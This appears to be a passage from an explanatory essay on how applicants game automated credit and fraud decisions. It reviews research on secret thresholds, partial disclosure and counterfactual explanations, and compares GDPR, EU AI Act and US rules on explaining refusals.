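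If the threshold is secret, a small mistake in applicants' guesses about it can change many decisions. In the earlier example, acceptance was worth up to 12 points of effort, so the decision-maker raised its threshold from 60 to 72, which only qualified applicants would find worth reaching. Suppose the new threshold is secret and applicants believe it is 71. Those who start between 59 and 71 raise their scores to 71 and stop, and those between 71 and 72 do nothing because they think they have passed. The decision-maker then rejects everyone who started between 60 and 72, although all of them are qualified. If applicants instead believe the threshold is 73, the only qualified applicants who fail are those who start between 60 and 61, because they think reaching it would take more effort than acceptance is worth.

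Under the paper's assumptions, secrecy can change a decision only from acceptance to refusal. Some of these refusals correct mistakes, because the applicant was unqualified, but secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the open rule makes. If the open rule gets 4 of every 100 applicants wrong and secrecy changes the result for 10, at most 4 of those changes are corrections and at least 6 are new mistakes. Secrecy therefore always hurts the decision-maker if it changes more than twice as many decisions as the open rule gets wrong.

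The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants estimated the rule from the features and results of other applicants. When they had few examples, their mistakes raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points compared with an open rule. With 4,096 examples each, the difference was still about 4 points. When examples were scarce, the lender also refused roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under an open rule. One simulated applicant would have passed with their true details, but changed them because nearly all the contacts they could learn from had failed, and was then refused too.

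These applicants followed a formula, and the lender wrongly assumed that they knew its rule. A lender that could predict their guesses could design its rule around them. Secrecy also doesn't always backfire. On one artificial dataset, it reduced errors however many examples applicants had. The Kenyan phone experiment, which had real participants, gives secrecy some support too, since even the gaming-resistant rule was somewhat more accurate when hidden.

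### Telling applicants part of the rule

A decision-maker can also reveal part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies applicants who share a belief about how likely each possible rule is. The decision-maker then truthfully narrows down the possibilities. For instance, a lender might say that it ignores collateral, or an employer might say that its interview will cover certain topics.

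Here is one of their examples with the numbers rescaled. Half of the applicants have a true score of 0 and half have 40, and only those with at least 30 are qualified. The actual threshold is 50. Acceptance adds 100 to an applicant's utility, and each extra point subtracts 1. Applicants think there is a 20% chance that the threshold is 10, a 10% chance that it is 50 and a 70% chance that it is 70.

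| What the decision-maker reveals | Unqualified applicant, starting at 0 | Qualified applicant, starting at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Aims for 70 and passes | Aims for 70 and passes |
| The threshold is 50 | Aims for 50 and passes | Aims for 50 and passes |
| The threshold is either 10 or 50 | Aims for 10 and fails | Aims for 50 and passes |

The partial statement makes applicants think that 10 is twice as likely as 50. The unqualified applicant can expect to gain 67 − 10 = 57 by aiming for 10, but is certain to gain 50 by aiming for 50. The qualified applicant already has more than 10 points, and gains by spending another 10 to be sure of passing.

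The decision-maker now gets every decision right, but only because the unqualified applicant spends 10 on a plan that could never work. The statement is true, but its effect depends on people still believing in a threshold that the decision-maker doesn't use, and on their exact beliefs. If applicants thought 10 and 50 were equally likely, the unqualified one would aim for 50 and pass.

A vague statement of the threshold can discourage applicants from changing anything. Suppose the decision-maker gives a range for the threshold, and applicants think every value in it is equally likely. If the range is at least as wide as the band of applicants who would respond to a known threshold (12 points in the earlier example), nobody responds, because each extra point adds too little to the expected reward to be worth the effort. If the range is narrower, everyone who responds aims for the top of it,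 even if the real threshold is lower.

How much to reveal depends partly on which mistakes matter most. For applicants with a single score, Cohen and colleagues prove that publishing the whole rule always leads to the fewest refusals of qualified people. Revealing nothing never leads to more approvals of unqualified people than publishing everything, though revealing part of the rule sometimes does better than either. Finding the best information to reveal is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly, but it becomes easy if applicants consider all the possible rules equally likely.

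### Withholding examples near the threshold

A lender can also explain its rule by publishing anonymous past applications with their results. *Margin-distancing for safe model explanation* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) proposes leaving out the cases closest to the threshold. Those cases are most helpful to applicants near the threshold, the only people who can reverse a decision with a limited change.

Suppose a lender's threshold is 60 and applicants know their own scores. If the lender publishes a refused application with 58 and an accepted one with 62, someone with 51 knows that 62 is enough. If the closest published examples are instead a refusal at 45 and an acceptance at 75, the threshold could be anywhere between them. If every threshold in that range seems equally likely, going from 51 to 63 raises the person's chance of acceptance by only 40 percentage points (12/30).

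Raising a score by r points can increase an applicant's chance of approval by at most r divided by the gap between the closest examples. Suppose applicants can raise their scores by up to 12 points, but will take the risk only if this adds more than 50 percentage points to their chance. The lender then needs a gap of at least 24 points. If they would take the risk for any increase above 25 percentage points, the gap has to be at least 48 points, and the lender can publish only very weak and very strong applications.

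For models with many features, Yan and Zhang consider every rule of a known type that fits the published examples. They look for the change that would actually reverse a refusal and most raises the applicant's estimated chance of success. The lender should withhold just enough examples to keep this increase below the level at which people would act, since publishing more examples makes the lender more transparent.

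Withholding more examples can make applicants more certain. Each omitted example leaves more rules possible, and if most of these agree with the real rule about a particular change, applicants become more confident that the change will work. Yan and Zhang prove that withholding more never makes applicants more certain for a simple kind of linear rule, if applicants consider all such rules equally likely and the features cover every direction evenly. Without these conditions, the guarantee can fail. For one family of linear rules, a change can always add at least a third to someone's chance of success, however much the lender withholds.

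The results on real credit data were more encouraging. Yan and Zhang removed up to 75% of the examples, starting with those closest to the threshold. With a linear model of the Taiwanese credit card data, certainty generally fell and soon levelled off, so withholding a few examples produced most of the reduction. With neural networks on another credit dataset, certainty also fell, but its maximum stayed very high if applicants knew the exact training settings.

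Margin-distancing gives the least relevant explanations to the people an explanation could help most. Someone who narrowly missed a loan sees successful applications that are far stronger than their own. The omissions also affect some groups more than others, because some groups have more members near the threshold. The method rules out counterfactual explanations, because a counterfactual gives an input that is certain to pass. Yan and Zhang treat every change as gaming, so their method makes no exception for an applicant who would really have paid off the debt.

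### Choosing the rule and the explanations together

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez make the opposite assumption, that every change is a real improvement. An organisation then wants applicants to respond, and can choose its explanations to encourage the most valuable changes. The lender chooses a rule π and a set A of at most k counterfactuals, and gives each refused applicant one of them. Its aim is to maximise the average of

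π(x)·(P(y = 1 | x) − γ)

after everyone has responded. Here π(x) is 1 if the lender approves someone with features x and 0 if not, P(y = 1 | x) is that person's chance of repaying, and γ is the chance at which the lender breaks even.

Suppose the lender breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. There are 100 applicants in each of three groups, weak, middle and strong, whose chances of repaying are 70%, 82% and 95%. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant. Changing features to match another group's costs 0.3 from weak to middle, 0.6 from middle to strong, and 0.9 from weak to strong. The table shows the formula's total for all 300 applicants. The last column shows what happens if applicants copy the recommended features without becoming more likely to repay.

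| What the lender does | Result if the changes are real | Result if the changes are faked |
|---|---|---|
| Explains nothing | 17 | 17 |
| Tells the weak group how to match the middle group | 19 | 7 |
| Tells the weak group how to match the strong group | 32 | 7 |
| Also refuses the middle group and tells it how to match the strong group | 45 | 7 |

If the changes are real, the lender does best by refusing the middle group, even though lending to it is already profitable. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove more generally that, once the lender has chosen its counterfactuals, its best rule is to refuse a profitable applicant if one of the counterfactuals describes a more reliable borrower whom the applicant would be willing to match. In the example, people in the middle group could have had loans with no effort but now have to make an effort of 0.6 each.

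If the changes are faked, every kind of explanation leaves the lender worse off than silence.

Limiting the lender to k counterfactuals makes it harder for outsiders to reconstruct the rule by posing as many different applicants. It also makes the best set hard to find, because a few explanations have to cover many kinds of applicant. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that finding this set is NP-hard, whether the rule is fixed or chosen together with the explanations. For a fixed rule, a simple method that adds the most profitable counterfactual at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. When the lender chooses the rule too, the guarantee is about 37%.

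The researchers tested both methods on Lending Club loans and the Taiwanese credit card data. Both earned the lender more than giving no explanations, recommending the easiest changes or recommending a diverse set of changes. On the credit card data, choosing better counterfactuals alone did not make most of those who responded more likely to repay, partly because nobody can erase a record of late payments. Changing the decision rule as well encouraged many more of them to make changes that the model treated as improvements.

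The method also worked well when applicants shared what they knew. In one test on the Lending Club data, some applicants received a second counterfactual at random and could follow whichever suited them better. Even when this happened often, the method was clearly better for the lender than the alternatives. In another test, the method left out credit card customers over 60, a relatively small group, until the researchers required explanations for every age group.

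### Recommending a change and stating its result

An organisation can start by making sure that its explanations don't harm applicants, rather than designing them mainly for its own profit. Vo and colleagues study explanations that recommend a change and state the prediction the model would then make. As the second section explained, an applicant who either follows such a recommendation or does nothing can't end up worse off. By contrast, LIME's advice left 95% of applicants worse off in the earlier simulation.

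The guarantee assumes that the applicant knows how much effort the change takes and that the decision-maker honours the stated result. It doesn't cover someone who treats the recommendation as a hint and makes a different change. If the lender recommends 90 on feature B, an applicant who stops at 85 to save effort may not benefit.

Vo and colleagues prove that, if the aim is to avoid harm, a recommendation can lead each applicant to the same response as a fuller explanation would. Suppose a list of feature weights leads someone to raise B to 90, which leaves them better off. The lender could instead have recommended raising B to 90 and stated the result, and the applicant would have accepted for the same reason. If the weights would have led the person to do nothing, the lender can recommend making no change.

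Knowing what to recommend is difficult. Three people with identical application forms might respond to the same weights in three different ways, because a change is easier for some than for others. If the lender gives them a single recommendation instead, they can only follow it or ignore it. Recommendations can therefore reproduce every harmless response to the weights only if people with the same features react to an explanation in the same way. Asking applicants about their preferences would help. For example, a car insurer could ask whether a customer would rather take a driving course or install a device that monitors their driving.

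Vo and colleagues also trained a model and its recommendations together, using the German dataset of 1,000 borrowers and 10,000 artificial borrowers generated from it. They compared this with three versions of a method that chose counterfactuals by balancing a better score against a smaller change. In these comparisons, the models still adapted to applicants' responses, but the method of choosing counterfactuals stayed fixed.

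| Method | F1 score | Applicants who followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Model and recommendations trained together | 0.90 | 84% |
| Fixed method, smallest penalty for large changes | 0.86 | 100% |
| Fixed method, medium penalty | 0.84 | 100% |
| Fixed method, largest penalty | 0.85 | 100% |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the lender approves bad borrowers or refuses good ones. Joint training made the lender's decisions more accurate, but about one applicant in six received a recommendation that wasn't worth following. They lost nothing by ignoring it, though they might have preferred an easier change.

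The experiment does not test resistance to gaming. A formula fitted to the original data determined whether each simulated borrower would repay, based on their features after the change, so in effect anyone who reported less debt really had less debt. The promise of no harm also applies to dishonest applicants. Someone who learns that £3,500 less debt will get them approved can hide that much debt with the same confidence as someone who pays it off.

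### What a lender learns from the choices people make

A lender that publishes its formula may see only the features people submit after adapting to the formula. If it instead waits for an application and then recommends changes, it sees the applicant's features before and after those changes. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, from June 2026, shows how to use these records to estimate how well a new rule would work before trying it on anyone.

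For example, suppose an applicant currently has a 20% chance of approval. The lender offers a small change that takes 1 unit of effort and raises the chance to 70%, and a large one that takes 3 units and raises it to 90%. Let α be how much a unit of effort matters to this person, on a scale where approval is worth 1. Doing nothing is then worth 0.2, the small change 0.7 − α, and the large change 0.9 − 3α. An applicant who makes the large change must have an α below 0.1, one who makes the small change must have an α between 0.1 and 0.5, and one who does nothing must have an α above 0.5.

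The lender can use many such choices to estimate how α varies with people's features. It can then predict how applicants would respond to a different rule and how much profit that rule would bring. The method assumes that the lender knows the relative effort of each change and that α follows a particular bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale.

In simulations on artificial data and an enlarged version of the German dataset, the estimates approached the correct values as the number of applicants grew. When the researchers used wrong values for people's sensitivity to effort, the estimates of profit stayed wrong. They also added 1,000 people who ignored the recommendations and changed their features at random. This distorted the results at first, but the effect faded as more people applied and the 1,000 became a smaller share of the total. If their share had stayed constant, the distortion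 might have lasted.

This method also treats reported changes as real, since the simulated profit depends only on the final features, the lender's decision and chance. But the same records could help a lender detect gaming, because they show which figures changed after the lender gave a recommendation.

### Which changes to recommend and check

The explanation that is most useful to an honest applicant is also the easiest for a dishonest one to act on, so a decision-maker can't help only the honest applicants by adjusting how much it reveals. It has to recommend changes that are hard to fake and that make applicants more likely to repay, then check whether applicants have really made them.

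The invented lender would have approved the refused applicant if they had owed £3,500 less or had lived at the same address for seven more years. Only paying off the debt made default less likely, so the lender should recommend that change and check for new loans that the applicant has left off the form.

Recommending a specific change also makes checking cheaper. Suppose a loan is worth 40 to the applicant, paying off the debt costs 30 and hiding it costs 5. Anyone whom the lender catches loses the loan and a further 20. If the chance of getting caught is p, hiding the debt brings an average gain of

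40(1 − p) − 20p − 5 = 35 − 60p

Paying off the loan brings a gain of 10, so the applicant does better by being honest if p, the chance of being caught, is above about 42%. Suppose one applicant in ten returns with the recommended reduction in debt, and a check always finds a hidden loan. The lender can then reach that level by checking about 42% of those who return, which is just over 4% of all applicants. Without a recommendation, applicants could make false claims about many different features, and the lender would have less idea which ones to check.

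*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that organisations can usually disclose a lot about their rules without any risk of gaming, because only some features are easy enough to manipulate. A lender can safely reveal how much it values a long record of payments if it gets that record from a credit bureau, but it needs to be more careful about revealing how many points an applicant would gain from savings that nobody checks.

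## Does the risk of gaming justify withholding an explanation?

A lender can limit gaming by choosing carefully which changes to recommend and check. It could also give refused applicants no explanation, but then honest applicants would lose the information too. Lawmakers therefore have to decide when, if ever, the risk of gaming justifies withholding an explanation.

### The case for withholding

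In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe how gaming harms everyone else. These harms are the best argument for secrecy, though the paper doesn't call for it as a general policy.

Gaming usually makes a model less accurate, which harms other borrowers because a lender that can no longer tell safe borrowers from risky ones has to charge everyone more or lend less. The size of the loss of accuracy is uncertain, but in the Kenyan phone experiment, publishing the standard rule seemed to raise its error by 23%.

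Gaming also takes information, time and sometimes a willingness to lie, so people who lack these subsidise people who have them. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of cardholders who pay cash for alcohol because they have learned, probably from a specialist website, that card companies look at recent purchases. Even if gaming left every decision as accurate as before, the effort would be wasted. For example, a driver who takes a long detour around a police checkpoint uses time and petrol without making anyone safer.

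The alternatives to secrecy can also hurt people. If a lender switches to features that are hard to change, such as postcode or occupation, more of its mistakes affect people in poor neighbourhoods and manual jobs. Collecting extra data to detect gaming is expensive and intrusive. If the lender keeps changing its model, only the most determined gamers may keep up. A lender that hides its rule can keep using an accurate feature without doing any of this.

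Fairness is also an argument against secrecy, because people with good advisers or well-informed friends can often work out a secret rule that others can't. Bambauer and Zarsky cite the legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz, who argues that unsophisticated people lose more when a system is harder to game. Bambauer and Zarsky also see some value in gaming, because it gives people some control over how others judge them. They don't rank these values, but ask lawmakers to be open about which ones they put first.

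A law can sometimes remove the reason for gaming. The US Affordable Care Act made health insurers charge healthy and sick people in the same area the same price for a plan, so customers no longer gain by appearing healthier than they are. But healthy people pay more than they otherwise would.

### The case against withholding

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that governments and companies exaggerate the threat of gaming. In their analysis, disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold at once:

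1. The model relies on features that are only loosely connected to what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns features that applicants can change.
3. Changing them is worth the effort, both individually and in whatever combination the model requires.
4. The change improves the applicant's score without making the applicant more deserving.

A decision-maker can often reveal a lot without meeting these conditions. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a parole board that wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but uses a model that predicts whether the police will arrest the prisoner again. Prisoners can't change which outcome the model predicts, so telling them doesn't help them game it, but it does let them object that arrests are a poor, and possibly biased, measure of violence. Showing people the data held about them is also usually safe and lets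 them correct mistakes.

Fooling a model can make a decision fairer. If a hiring model has learned racial bias from past decisions, an applicant who changes the name on their CV to avoid that bias may be correcting an error.

Cofone and Strandburg also point out that decision-makers may have other motives for secrecy. A model built on weak features is easy to game and hard to defend, so the threat of gaming is a convenient excuse for hiding it. They describe a software company that screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines. The company could keep this rule secret, or switch to grades in software engineering courses and publish the new rule. Grades are easy to check with a university, and applicants who try to improve them will probably learn something useful.

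The evidence in earlier sections supports the four conditions better than it supports the claim that they rarely all hold at once. Cofone and Strandburg expect complex models to be hard to game because applicants would have to coordinate many changes. But on the home equity data, 41% of refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, and they could have learned which one from a counterfactual. Cofone and Strandburg also consider false data a minor threat because decision-makers can verify data or get it from third parties. But in Colombia, the officials who controlled the data seem to have falsified it on a huge scale once they had the formula.

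They see no gaming in Canadian mortgage lending, where banks are open about assessing risk using features such as income, employment and liquid assets. They give no data for this example of harmless disclosure, and it depends on the banks checking the information.

### A credit refusal and a fraud alert

Suppose the invented lender refuses a loan, and a card company blocks a £900 payment because it is unusually large for that customer. The four conditions give different results in the two cases:

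| Condition | Credit refusal | Fraud alert |
|---|---|---|
| Loose connection to what matters | Yes for years at an address, less so for debt | Yes, since many large payments are honest |
| The person can change the feature | Yes for debt, but only by lying for past years at an address | Yes, at once |
| The change is worth the effort | Mainly for people who narrowly missed approval | Almost always for a thief |
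| The change leaves the facts as they were | Not if the applicant really pays off debt | Yes, since a smaller theft is still a theft |

An explanation of the credit refusal will help some people improve and others cheat. In an earlier example, the lender made an average of £155 on a loan to someone who had really paid off £3,500 of debt. It lost an average of £300 on a loan to someone whose default risk had stayed at 20%. The lender comes out ahead if its explanations lead to at least two real improvements for every successful fake.

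Now suppose that they lead to 100 real improvements and 60 fakes. The lender makes £15,500 on the first group and loses £18,000 on the second, a net loss of £2,500, so it would rather explain nothing. But if each loan is worth £200 to an honest applicant after the effort of paying off the debt, those 100 people gain £20,000, far more than the lender loses. As Cofone and Strandburg argue, what is best for the decision-maker may not be best for society. The lender in this example wouldn't need secrecy either, because catching 10 of the 60 fakes would put it back in profit, before the cost of the checks.

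Explaining the fraud alert has no comparable benefit. A thief who learns that payments above £800 trigger an alert can spend £790 instead, and do the same with the next stolen card. No change to the payment would entitle the thief to the money. The real cardholder mostly wants the payment to go through, and can usually achieve that by confirming their identity. So the card company is justified in keeping the £800 limit secret.

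Bambauer and Zarsky make a similar point about police searches. Innocent drivers have little reason to study how the police choose cars to stop, because a mistaken stop does them little harm, while drug smugglers have a strong reason to. If the smugglers learn the rule, a greater share of the people the police stop will be innocent.

Withholding an explanation is harder to justify if the bank closes the customer's account. The customer then has much more to lose, and proving their identity may not help. The bank could still tell them what it suspects, what kinds of records it used and how to challenge the decision. It could show the exact rule only to an independent reviewer.

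### What the UK guidance recommends

*Explaining decisions made with AI* is joint guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its *Benefits and risks* page advises organisations to start by assuming they will be as open as possible about the reasons for a decision. They should limit what they tell people only if they find this necessary, and should justify and document the choice.

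In its guidance, the ICO accepts that organisations have a stronger need to limit information when they use AI to detect wrongdoing, such as fraud, particularly in the "rationale explanation", which covers the reasons for a decision. Even then, it says they should explain as much of the reasoning as they can. In other settings, the ICO sees relatively few risks in giving more detail, and expects that it will often help people make legitimate changes that benefit both them and the organisation.

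It takes a similar view of trade secrets. It expects that the explanations it recommends won't normally reveal them, but organisations that need to leave out details such as feature weights may do so if they record why. An applicant who received the weights would know the direction and strength of each feature's effect, but not necessarily how far they were from the threshold.

The ICO's guidance is advice on how to comply with the law, and it doesn't specify how much gaming would justify withholding a reason. The ICO put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. In July 2026, the advice on gaming was still online with a notice that it might change.

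### The European right to an explanation

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation uses only automated means to make a decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers had disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

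The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the automated credit check, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say more. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year.

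The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach, ruling that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Sending a complex formula is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it, and a model's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile like this one, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

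Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual. It gives the direction of a change and, if it names a change large enough to reverse the decision, the distance to the threshold by that route. It needn't reveal how much the score responds to smaller changes. It also doesn't identify which features the applicant can change, though most people can judge that for themselves. Under the judgment, this is one acceptable kind of explanation, so a company may be able to comply by giving another kind that is less useful for gaming.

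Trade secrecy can limit the right, but a company can't decide that alone. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The judgment found that an Austrian law conflicts with the GDPR because it generally denied people access if it would endanger a trade secret.

The judgment doesn't mention gaming. Bambauer and Zarsky observed in 2018 that European law often balanced transparency against trade secrets but rarely considered gaming. A lender might argue that its formula is valuable only because applicants don't know how to game it, and the authority or court would have to assess that claim. The GDPR allows EU and national laws to restrict access in order to prevent or detect crime, so a bank has a clearer basis for withholding its fraud rules if a specific law permits it.

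Since leaving the EU, the UK has had its own version of the GDPR. British courts may take the 2025 judgment into account, but they don't have to follow it.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, as Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 86 wouldn't normally help the cardholder whose payment was blocked.

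Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a refused borrower would probably learn which features mattered most. The article doesn't expressly require the lender to say which way a feature would need to change, how the score would respond, or how far the score was from the threshold. It also doesn't name gaming or trade secrecy as exceptions, but other EU or national laws may limit the right to an explanation.

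It is unclear whether borrowers can already use this right. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the Act was amended. That chapter has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended *Article 113*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The requirements for systems such as credit models now start on 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

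The postponed provisions include the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk. Article 86 could be read as already covering credit models, because they are on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It could also be read as not applying to them yet, on the view that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court or the legislature settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

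### The American duty to give reasons

The American duty is more specific than the European ones but requires less detail. As the first section described, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. This applies even when they use complex models, although the regulator has withdrawn its circular on such models.

A reason such as "length of residence" gives an applicant none of the four pieces of information they need, though "insufficient credit experience" at least shows the direction. The regulation doesn't let a lender withhold its reasons because of gaming or trade secrecy, but such an exception is less necessary because lenders can already leave out how and why a factor counted. The duty to give reasons concerns credit applications, so it normally doesn't apply to a fraud alert on a card payment.

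Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires disclosure of the four main factors that hurt a person's credit score. Bambauer and Zarsky note that people can use this information to game their scores. But the same law lets lenders obtain credit reports without the applicant's consent, so an applicant who knows that missed payments count can't hide them by leaving them off a form.

| Duty | Direction | Response of the score | Distance to the threshold | Which features can change | Gaming or trade secrecy as a limit |
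|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the company explains how different data would change the result | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the stated change reverses the decision | Not stated | Trade secrecy, case by case; gaming not named |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | Not expressly | No | No | Not stated | Neither named, but other laws may limit the right |
| US reasons for refusing credit | Sometimes, from the wording | No | No | Not stated | Neither |

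All three duties leave a lender some choice about what to explain. The invented lender could recommend paying off debt, as the last section suggested. If asked under the GDPR which data it used, it would have to name length of residence, but it might not have to say how many years would be enough. Withholding that number would make the easier lie less obvious.

The lender could use the same freedom to protect itself from criticism. Bordt and colleagues warn that a bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests, so the bank has an incentive to choose explanations that make its decisions hard to contest. An applicant can't tell whether a lender has left out a detail to prevent gaming or to hide a feature it couldn't defend. A regulator or court that sees the withheld information is more likely to find out.
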